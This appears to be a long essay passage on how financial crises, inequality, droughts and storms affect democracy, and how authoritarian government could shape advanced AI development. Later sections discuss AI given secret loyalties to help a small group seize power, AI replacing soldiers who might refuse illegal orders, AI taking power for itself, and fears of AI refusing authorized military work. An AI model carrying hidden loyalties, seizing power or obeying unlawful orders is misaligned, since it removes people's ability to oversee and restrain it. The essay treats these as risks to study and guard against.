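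Funke and colleagues also checked whether any bad recession has the same effect. They compared financial crises with ordinary recessions and "macro disasters", which are recessions deeper than the average financial crisis but without a banking collapse. The table shows the estimated rise in the far-right vote five years after each kind of downturn began. The figures are 100 times the change in the logarithm of the vote share, which is roughly the percentage change in that share.

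| Period | Financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Macro disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014 | 33 | 8 | 12 (uncertain) |
| 1919–1938 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
| 1950–2014 | 36 | 9 (uncertain) | 29 (very uncertain) |

Funke and colleagues conclude that financial crises have different political effects from other economic shocks. One of their explanations is that voters excuse a government for an oil shock or a natural disaster, but blame a banking collapse on bad policy and favouritism. Bank bailouts then make people angrier. In the post-war data, governments temporarily gained support during macroeconomic disasters because people rallied behind them.

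The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The post-war estimate for macro disasters has a standard error of 25, so the true effect could be zero or larger than that of a financial crisis. Between the wars, every kind of downturn helped the far right. People who worry about this scenario have that period in mind because most of Europe's democracies failed then. But the interwar results depend partly on just two countries, Germany and Italy.

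The far right can win more votes without gaining control of a government. After 1950, a financial crisis cut the governing parties' share of the vote by about four percentage points and added about one party to parliament. These changes make a country harder to govern, but they also make it harder for anyone to win a majority like the one that let Orbán rewrite Hungary's constitution without opposition votes. A crisis usually leads to a weak government facing more street protests rather than to a strong ruler.

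The effects also fade. The rise in the far-right vote is no longer statistically clear after the eighth year, and most of the political changes have disappeared by the tenth. But a temporary shift in votes can put someone in power for much longer than the shift lasts. The Nazis won 18.3% of the vote in 1930 and over 40% in March 1933, then held no more free elections, so voters could not remove them even if their anger faded. Orbán took office in 2010, two years after the global crash, and stayed for 16 years, though Hungary is not one of the 20 countries in the data and the crash was not the only reason he won.

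### Inequality and elected leaders who weaken democracy

Income inequality, a slower kind of economic stress, may matter more for the later steps. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, asked which democracies elect leaders who weaken them. They counted a country as eroding if V-Dem's ratings showed a clear decline both in checks on the government by courts and legislatures and in checks by voters, journalists and civil society. They also required the decline to result from a power grab by the leader. Among 92 countries between 1995 and 2020, they found 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average.

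They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything. Their simplest model gives the chance that a country with Gini coefficient *G* is eroding in a given year:

$$P(\text{eroding}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.93 - 0.067\,G}}$$

The chance is about 4% at Sweden's level of inequality (26.4 in 2017), 8.4% at the United States' level (38.4), and 31% at the level of South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

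These numbers count every year of a period of erosion, which may last a decade, so the chance that erosion will start in a given year is lower. If periods last nine years regardless of inequality, that chance is about 0.5% for a country like Sweden, 1% for one like the United States and 5% for one like South Africa. Erosion also does not always end in breakdown.

The link with inequality held across more than 100 variations of the model. It held with four different sources for the Gini coefficient, and with inequality of wealth instead of income. It also held when Rau and Stokes compared countries with their own pasts. When Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleagues made the same kind of comparison, the link between national income and democracy disappeared, although their study covered a different period and outcome.

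Rau and Stokes think it is unlikely that the cause runs the other way, with leaders who attack democracy making their countries more unequal. This is partly because incomes became more equal under some of these leaders, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, who both weakened democracy from the left.

They suggest that inequality works partly through polarization. People who feel left behind resent elites, immigrants or minorities, and leaders encourage the resentment. Voters who despise the other party are then more willing to forgive their own side for breaking the rules. Polarization predicts democratic erosion, but inequality still predicts it after they account for polarization, so polarization cannot be the whole explanation. People in unequal countries may also lose faith in courts and legislatures, and so see little reason to defend them.

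Inequality predicts which democracies are at risk better than it predicts when they will erode. When Rau and Stokes added the calendar year to their model, each additional year raised the odds of erosion about as much as a 2.5-point increase on the Gini scale. Ten years therefore had about twice the effect of moving from Swedish to American inequality. They interpret this as contagion, because leaders seem to copy one another. Correa and Morales followed Hugo Chávez in rewriting their constitutions, and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol was followed by a very similar one in Brazil two years later. But anything else that changed steadily over those 25 years, such as internet use, could produce the same pattern, and forecasters can't tell whether the trend will continue without knowing what caused it.

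They also found that older democracies are no safer from erosion than young ones, and that national wealth gives at most modest protection. Treisman thinks that age and wealth make American democracy extremely unlikely to fail, but he was studying breakdown rather than erosion, so both can be right. An old, rich democracy may be about as likely as any other to elect a leader who attacks its courts, but much less likely to become an autocracy as a result. If so, age and wealth help mainly at the last step, when other institutions and the voters have to stop the leader.

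### What job losses from AI might do

Mass unemployment among office workers would be a new kind of shock, so forecasts of its political effects have to rely on analogies. The closest seems to be a banking collapse, because there would be visible winners, many people would think the government could have prevented the job losses, and voters might believe that politicians had sided with the companies. Any rescue money that went to companies instead of workers would probably have the same effect as a bank bailout. But the shock might instead resemble a macro disaster, in which people rally behind a government that seems to be doing its best.

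Inequality could rise as well. In the model above, a ten-point increase in the American Gini coefficient would raise the chance of being in a period of erosion from 8.4% to about 15%. Rau and Stokes found that the share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than other measures. This is worrying if most of the gains from AI go to people who own shares in a few companies.

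However, Rau and Stokes's main measure is inequality after taxes and benefits, which governments can change. In the invented economy used earlier to illustrate Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the richest 10% earn 82% of all income after automation. This gives a Gini coefficient of 72 before tax, far beyond anything in Rau and Stokes's data. If voters get the 80% tax they want, the Gini after taxes and benefits falls to 21, which is lower than Sweden's. The danger to democracy arises where incomes have become very unequal and the government has not yet redistributed them, or where the owners can block redistribution.

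Unlike the other kinds of stress, anger over the large-scale automation of office work would probably peak after the transition had begun, because that automation would be part of the transition. It is therefore a poor explanation for how democracy might collapse beforehand, but it could be a good one for how a democracy that entered the transition in fairly good health might then get into trouble.

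### Droughts that helped democracy

Climate stress does not always favour autocrats. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) found that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004 made dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

A simple comparison of recessions and revolutions can mislead, because badly run countries may have both weak economies and unstable politics. Brückner and Ciccone therefore used rainfall, which no government controls, so a dry year is close to a random experiment. They compared each country's rainfall with its own average and trend, and removed anything that affected the whole region in the same year.

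When rainfall was 10% lower, income per person fell by about 0.8% in the same year. In the following year, the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy rose by 1.25 percentage points, about a third of the average annual chance of 3.6%. Madagascar held free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and droughts also came before Mali's competitive elections in 1992 and Mozambique's multiparty constitution.

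Their explanation applies Acemoglu and Robinson's point that when the threat of revolt is temporary, people don't believe a ruler's promises of money, so the ruler has to concede elections instead. A drought creates a temporary threat because, until the rains return, people have less income to lose by joining an uprising.

In the less agricultural half of the countries, dry years had no clear effect on either income or democracy. This is evidence that drought affected democracy through income. If it had worked in some other way, for example because dry roads made it easier to gather in the capital, it should have affected politics in those countries too.

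The study includes only about 25 transitions to democracy. Its rainfall estimates also combine satellite data with rain gauges. When Brückner and Ciccone used gauges alone, they found no clear effect of rainfall on income for the same years. They blame a shortage of working gauges, whose number fell from about 40 per country in the 1960s to eight after 2000. This is plausible, but the finding still depends on which rainfall data are right.

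The study also provides little evidence on the opposite danger, that drought might destroy a democracy. Brückner and Ciccone found no clear effect, but they had only about 14 democratic failures to examine. Their estimate pointed towards fewer failures after dry years, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

The result is also hard to apply to climate change because the argument requires bad weather to be temporary, which makes the ruler's promises hard to believe. If a country becomes permanently drier, its people may stay just as ready to revolt next year, so the ruler has a reason to keep paying them. A lasting change in climate could therefore produce more handouts without leading to elections. More variable weather, with sharp droughts between good years, would fit the argument better.

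### Storms that helped autocrats

Storms, by contrast, seem to have made island countries less democratic. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries that were hit by storms between 1950 and 2020 with those that were not. They chose islands because a major storm can cross most of a small island country but usually damages only one region of a large country. They found that storms lowered a country's democracy score by 4.25% in the following year. If that percentage refers to the full 20-point range of the Polity scale they used, the fall is a little under one point.

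In their account, a government hit by a storm must either pay for relief or risk an uprising. It pays for relief and restricts political rights at the same time. People accept the restrictions because they need the help. Their main example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks later, a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the capital. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him sweeping powers to deal with the emergency. He organised relief quickly and kept the country under martial law until 1934. By then he had silenced all opposition or driven it underground.

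Foreign disaster aid may make authoritarian drift easier. According to Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, the loss of democracy was associated with disaster aid but not with ordinary development aid. Rahman's explanation is that donors often require democratic reforms in return for development aid, while governments can spend disaster aid much more freely. But attaching political conditions to disaster aid could delay it when people need it most.

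Rahman told Grist that he and his colleagues believed theirs was the first paper to show that natural disasters cause autocratic leadership. Storms are a good way to test for a cause, because a country's politics doesn't affect whether a storm hits it. But the storm-free islands include Iceland and Singapore, which differ from Haiti and Fiji in many other ways. The statistical method removes permanent differences and steady trends, but would not remove a tendency for politics in poorer islands to be more volatile.

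It is also harder to show that storms explain why some islands remain autocratic for decades than to show the one-year effect. A country that lost a point after a storm and regained it two years later would not become a lasting autocracy. The losses would have to accumulate, either because storms came faster than countries recovered or because rulers kept their emergency powers. Trujillo kept his, but he may well have become a dictator without the hurricane.

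The droughts and the storms both made governments fear an uprising, but the outcomes may have differed because the governments could do more about one than the other. A drought lowers incomes across the countryside for a season, and a poor autocracy may have little relief to offer. After a storm, the government hands out food and shelter, often with foreign money, and has an excuse to put soldiers on the streets. If this is right, whether climate damage strengthens or weakens a government depends on whether it controls relief that it can hand out.

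Voters in a democracy can also remove the government. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that voters punish leaders for droughts, floods and even shark attacks, though less so when the government responds vigorously. This makes climate stress less useful to a leader already in office who wants to weaken democracy, unless that leader handles disasters well.

None of this evidence comes from the kind of country likely to build transformative AI first. Drought had no clear effect even in the less agricultural half of sub-Saharan Africa, where farming still made up 18% of the economy on average. Storms had no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, but Rahman and colleagues note that it had no significant effect on American politics or the economy at the national level. Climate damage could still affect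 rich democracies indirectly, perhaps by increasing migration or by causing a financial crisis after property values collapse. These routes are plausible, but studies of African rainfall and island storms don't show how likely they are.

### How much stress adds to the risk

Even if stress makes democracies considerably more fragile, the effect may take too long to matter. If a democracy has a yearly risk of breakdown *r*, its risk over *n* years is

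$$P(\text{breakdown within } n \text{ years}) = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

Suppose the risk is normally 0.5% a year and stress doubles it to 1%. Both numbers are invented, but a doubling is not absurd, since in Rau and Stokes's model the chance of erosion roughly doubles between Swedish and American levels of inequality. In the middle row of the table, stress builds gradually, so the yearly risk rises in equal steps and reaches 1% in the twentieth year.

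| Yearly risk of breakdown | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Rises gradually to 1% | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Doubles to 1% immediately | 4.9% | 18.2% |

Climate change is closest to the gradual stress in the middle row, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the risk if the transition begins within five years and almost five points if it begins in twenty. The first figure is far smaller than the uncertainty in the other numbers. People who expect transformative AI before 2030 can therefore largely ignore climate change when forecasting the politics of the transition, but those who expect it in the late 2040s have reason to include it.

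A financial crisis could matter much sooner, because it can begin at any time and voters react within a few years. Funke and colleagues found that the far-right vote peaked about five years after a crisis began. A crash in 2027 would therefore help far-right parties most in about 2032, and most of the effect would be gone by 2037. If the transition happens in the early 2030s, financial crises deserve more attention than other kinds of stress, though nobody can say whether one will happen.

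The table also assumes that the stress occurs. If there is a 60% chance that it does, an immediate doubling adds about five points to the twenty-year risk on average, instead of almost nine. The full scenario requires several other things to happen too:

$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(S)\; P(D \mid S)\; P(L \mid S, D)\; P(F \mid S, D, L)$$

The scenario requires severe stress before the transition (*S*), widespread demand for a leader who ignores the usual limits (*D*), such a leader winning office and using the opportunity (*L*), and the courts, the legislature and the voters failing to stop them (*F*). Someone might give these steps probabilities of 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. None of them sounds unlikely, but the whole scenario then has a probability of only 3.6%. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every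 added detail makes it less probable.

That small number would also more than double, to 8.4%, if each step were ten percentage points more likely. A forecaster can easily be ten points too low on every step, especially by forgetting that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. A country angry enough to elect such a leader may also have judges and legislators who are afraid to resist, so the last step could be much more likely than in normal times.

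Democracies can also fail without this scenario. The United States had no banking collapse in 2025, when V-Dem recorded its sharpest decline. A forecaster who gives the stress scenario a 3.6% probability could reasonably think authoritarian rule is several times more likely, because leaders can gain power through a close election, a personal following or an unpopular opponent.

If a country already has such a leader in office, the first three steps no longer matter, and the risk in this example is the 30% chance that nothing stops the leader. New stress could then help democracy, because recessions and badly handled floods are common reasons for governments to lose elections. Leaders who benefit from hard times were usually in opposition when those times began.

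## How authoritarian government would affect the building of advanced AI

Private companies build the most capable AI in the United States. A president who wanted to use it to escape the usual limits on power would have to take over a company, pressure one into cooperating, or find one that was already willing.

### Pressure without nationalization

The most direct way for a government to control an AI company is to nationalize it, or take ownership of it. An American president would find this legally difficult. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A loyal Congress could give a president that authority. But a president can also put a lot of pressure on a company without owning it, because the government is a large customer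 and can tell its other suppliers not to do business with that company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example so far. According to the company's court filing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

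On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could instead have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought AI elsewhere.

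The ban on contractors makes this method so powerful. Imagine an AI company that earns 5% of its revenue from the government and 40% from firms that also have defense contracts. If the government stops buying from the company, it loses 5% of its revenue, but if the government also makes those firms choose between the company and the Pentagon, it could lose 45%. Other AI companies that see this happen may give in before anyone threatens them.

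### What the courts allowed

Anthropic sued under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin, who called the government's record of its reasons "slim", ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her finding that the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly for criticizing it, and could give no real reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

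On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work it considered necessary and authorized. The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly and honestly enforced its restrictions.

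The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. This ban is much narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced, and Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remains in force. So American courts can still rule against a president in a dispute about AI, at least in part. Of the four judges, only the two Trump nominated sided with his administration. This might reflect loyalty, but the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that both had leaned heavily towards national security concerns in the past.

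The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than this one result. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict". This argument favours the government more as the military comes to depend more on AI. Judges who reason this way will defer to the government most during the transition, when control of AI is most important.

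Courts are also slow. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if that prediction is right, the dispute had lasted almost nine months by then. If AI takes over AI research during 2027, a company could win its case after the systems at issue are obsolete.

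The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier the military depends on deciding which lawful uses the military may make of its product. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A government with no authoritarian ambitions could also demand the right to every lawful use, so the demand alone is weak evidence of a government's character. The attempt to cut the company off from unrelated customers is much more worrying.

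Thayer's argument also depends on who decides what is lawful. "All lawful uses" is a limit only if courts and legislatures are independent. A government that has weakened them can have its own lawyers approve mass surveillance, and a company's refusal might then be one of the few obstacles left. Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company has an interest in describing the ruling that way, but the majority's reasoning would apply to any AI supplier that builds in restrictions the Pentagon dislikes.

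Congress could settle the matter by deciding which military uses of AI are legal, but the new Democratic majority could not override Trump's veto.

### How weak checks make a seizure of power easier

A government that controls advanced AI might use it to seize power outright. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could eventually do this in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

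- Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build AI could give it secret loyalties, which would stay hidden until after governments or armies had started to rely on it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at things like strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks.

Each of these is easier when checks on the executive are weak. A legislature that asks questions can find out who has access to the most capable systems and whose instructions those systems follow. An inspector general can investigate a department that replaces its staff with AI answering to one person, and a journalist can report it. Trump probably wasn't thinking about AI when he dismissed many inspectors general, but he removed some of the people best placed to notice this kind of problem.

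Weak checks also make a coup harder to distinguish from ordinary government. A president who can issue orders without much scrutiny could gain exclusive access to powerful AI through a series of decisions about security clearances and procurement. Each decision might look administrative, and there might be no single moment when anyone felt obliged to resist.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their best models. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Most of these safeguards increase the number of people who would have to cooperate or stay silent for a seizure of power to succeed.

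Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An outside auditor could look for secret loyalties, although the promised controls focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. The promises cover only what companies do, so they don't protect against a government that misuses AI. They are also voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress should eventually make it law.

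Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so there is no historical evidence on how likely one is. The plotters would need extremely capable AI that does what they want. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, because they could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with goals of its own could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would make both human and AI takeover more likely.

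### Soldiers who can refuse

Coups and crackdowns have always needed many people to obey. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal doesn't always stop them. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army court-martialled him and other units carried out the massacre that June.

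Suppose that an illegal order requires the cooperation of *n* officers, and that each has a probability *r* of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that they all obey is

$$P(\text{all obey}) = (1-r)^n$$

Suppose an order succeeds only if all 20 officers obey, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The order then succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of the officers, it succeeds about 59% of the time, and if AI replaces all 20, it always succeeds. Real officers also watch one another. As in Kuran's model of protest, one open refusal may encourage others, while a few quick arrests may prevent them.

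AI could also be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. A developer could train a model to reject them, and the model would have no career or family for a dictator to threaten. But copies of the same model will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so one training decision would replace thousands of individual decisions by soldiers and police, giving enormous power to whoever makes it or can later reverse it.

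Buying AI from several suppliers would make it more likely that at least one system refuses an order. If an order needed AI from four companies, and each company's AI had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would obey only about 6% of the time. These chances would not be independent if the government could threaten every supplier in the same way. A government that drops suppliers whose AI refuses would also eventually be left with only those whose AI obeys.

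This makes the Anthropic ruling important beyond one contract. Katsas's opinion treats the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason to exclude it from military systems. The disputed restrictions cover uses that the Pentagon considers lawful, so the ruling doesn't establish that the government may insist on AI that obeys illegal orders. But a model has to act without a court ruling on whether an order is lawful. If it wrongly refuses a lawful order, its supplier may lose the Pentagon's business, and if it obeys an unlawful one, the supplier may face no penalty. Companies therefore have a financial reason to build AI that obeys when an order's legality is unclear.

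People's ability to refuse orders will disappear gradually, because engineers, technicians and soldiers will have to maintain military AI for some time. The danger is greatest once they are no longer needed, probably late in the transition.

### Loyal officials and fast decisions

How authoritarian a government is could also affect how well it handles AI when nobody is trying to seize power. Alyssa Vance, whose forecast of dictatorship across the West is doing badly so far, argued more convincingly that officials chosen for their loyalty will mishandle AI policy. They may know less about the subject, and they have more reason to hide bad news, such as evidence that a system their president has praised is unsafe.

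Trump's Super Intelligence Force is an early test. He announced it in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton has no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He was a Wall Street lawyer, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The other members, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office after many years in venture capital.

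These people are experienced, and governments of every kind put lawyers in charge of technical subjects, so their backgrounds are weak evidence for Vance's point. How they handle unwelcome information will be better evidence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. That puts the deadline at about February 1, 2027. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, so a report recommending it would suggest that the force's members can disagree with him. A report opposing regulation would be harder to interpret, because the members might sincerely agree with him.

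Unlike Vance, some people expect a centralized state to handle AI better because it can act quickly and make companies cooperate. China's response to COVID-19 supports both views, because the government was slow to accept bad news but then reacted faster than almost any democracy could have. On January 3, 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. Less than three weeks later, the government shut down the city of about 11 million people.

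China has also shown that it can restrict AI products. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike AI agents as new rules approached. This is good evidence that Chinese companies obey their regulators, but much weaker evidence that the government would slow down its most advanced AI, because humanlike agents are consumer products and the state loses little military or economic power by limiting them.

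Centralized governments might also find it easier to agree with each other on a slowdown. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, while China's leader faces no comparable obstacle. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. But a leader who can sign an agreement without anyone's permission can usually break it just as easily. Elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory face the same problem when they promise money to the poor. Legislatures, courts and journalists make it harder for a country to reach an agreement but also harder for it to cheat in secret, so they help if the main difficulty is trust and hurt if it is lack of time.

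### The argument that democracies must win the race

Many people who worry about authoritarian AI conclude that democracies should build transformative AI first. They argue that if the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, that country should be a democracy, and that slowing down would only hand the advantage to China. The Trump administration makes a similar argument that doesn't rely much on democracy. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first would make the country better able to deal with AI's risks.

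The democratic version assumes that the winner will still be a democracy when it wins. Bright Line Watch's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2032 the United States will have unfair elections and weak checks on power, or worse. That estimate may be too high, but even half that figure would matter to the argument.

In an invented example, the future is worth 100 if a democracy leads, 50 if an authoritarian government does, and 0 if AI takes over. Without a race, the democracy currently ahead has a 60% chance of building transformative AI first, and people have a 90% chance of keeping control of it. Racing raises the democracy's chance to 80% but makes AI less safe. The table shows how far the chance of keeping control could fall from 90% before racing did more harm than good.

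| Chance that the leading country stays a democracy | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of keeping control |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points |
| 65% | 7.7 points |
| 65% without a race, 50% with one | 0.6 points |
| 0% | None |

Uncertainty about the leading country's politics only slightly weakens the case for racing. The case nearly disappears if the race itself makes that country less democratic. That could happen if judges keep deferring to the military about AI, if secrecy prevents Congress from asking questions, or if a president uses the rivalry with China to justify emergency powers. People who want a democracy to win therefore have a strong reason to protect its courts and elections during the race.

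The two authoritarian outcomes would create different dangers, though the example treats them as equally bad. If an authoritarian rival took the lead, the democracies would still exist and would have strong reasons to resist it. They might have nuclear weapons, and they might catch up if the lead were small. If the leading democracy turned authoritarian, there might be no other democracy strong enough to resist it. Its allies might also have shared chips and secrets with it while they still trusted it.

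A country that has recently become authoritarian may find it easier to change back than China would, where citizens have no national election at which they could remove their government. It still has experienced judges, opposition parties and voters who remember fair elections, as Hungary did when it removed Orbán. But that took Hungarians 16 years, and elections might stop being a threat to a government with advanced AI much sooner. A rival's victory is therefore the greater danger if the lead is large and hard to reverse, but if the leading country's allies have given up their ability to act without it, the greater danger is that the leading country itself becomes authoritarian.

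### Whether companies hold the power instead

All of this assumes that governments can control AI companies. The companies train the models, are the first to learn what the models can do, and employ most of the people who understand them. A company's head, rather than a government, could give an AI secret loyalties. Governments also take a lot of advice from the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the venture capitalist David Sacks both advise Trump on AI. The White House Accord leaves it to each company's board to make sure the company keeps its promises.

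The Anthropic dispute suggests that a company's power is quite limited while it has competitors. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems early in 2026, and the company could only ask the courts to stop it. A company with a long lead would have much more power, because the military could not simply replace its product with a competitor's. Its systems might also help it find ways to resist or influence the government.

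Authoritarian governments have usually been able to dominate even very large companies. In October 2020 the Chinese billionaire Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the stock market launch of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ant's payment system had made it rich and useful, but it gave Ma no way to resist the police or the courts. An AI company might be able to resist if its systems ran the army or the police, so a government that wants to stay in charge has good reason not to let one company supply both.

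Even if companies become more powerful than governments, the kind of government still matters. A state with independent courts and a working legislature can force a company to accept inspections, or break it up. An authoritarian leader might prefer a deal in which the company supplies obedient AI and the leader protects it from competitors and the law. Neither could easily seize power without the other, since the company has no legal authority over soldiers and officials, and the leader cannot build AI to replace them.

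## Whether an authoritarian future would be worse

A leader who used AI to seize power might still treat people well, and AI could make the world so rich that almost any government could afford to. How bad lasting authoritarian rule would be depends partly on who holds power and who can restrain them.

- In a personal dictatorship, one person can overrule everyone else, as Stalin could.
- Under party rule, an organisation outlives its leaders and chooses their successors, as the Chinese Communist Party did after Mao.
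- In an oligarchy, a small group shares power, and each member has resources that the others cannot easily take.
- In an unelected but constrained government, voters cannot remove the rulers, but independent courts and settled law limit them. Hong Kong in its last decades under Britain came close, though its governors answered to elected ministers in London.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

"The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), makes one of the best-known arguments that such rule could be among the worst things ever to happen to humanity. It concerns only totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature and therefore control nearly every part of life. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

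Caplan argues that totalitarianism also does harm indirectly, because people are afraid to report bad news and their rulers miss approaching disasters. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast.

The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, but Caplan thinks this was partly luck. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved. Change came from successors such as Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because officials could see that people in freer countries lived better. Under a world government, officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and a ruler who never died would have no successor to change course.

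Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also gave estimates that assume particular developments.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
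| Only one country remains | 25% |

He admits that these numbers are guesses. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government, which would account for nearly all the risk. He therefore fears that people will unite the world to prevent some other catastrophe and in doing so create a worse one.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that anyone whom the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. That attitude makes sense if world government would take centuries to emerge, as he expected. In a footnote, he rejected Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, because he thought rivals would learn the secret too quickly. Someone who agrees with MacAskill that a small lead in AI could become decisive should think the danger is much closer.

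Caplan's 5% is also far below Garfinkel's estimate of the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy in a thousand years. Garfinkel first put that chance at 80% and later lowered it to 65%. The two forecasts are compatible because Garfinkel's includes every kind of undemocratic government. If both are right, at most about one in 16 of the less democratic futures would be the kind Caplan describes using the 80% figure, or one in 13 using the 65% figure.

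### Cruel rulers and missing critics

MacAskill's objections also apply to less extreme regimes. In his Forethought essay making the case for lock-in, he argues that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person might torture enemies for entertainment. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* similarly argues that a person who decides to take over is probably less moral than average.

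If 1% of people are sadists, and a sadist is five times as likely as anyone else to seize absolute power, then about 5% of dictators would be sadists. A 5% chance of a sadistic dictator is a large risk when nobody can remove them.

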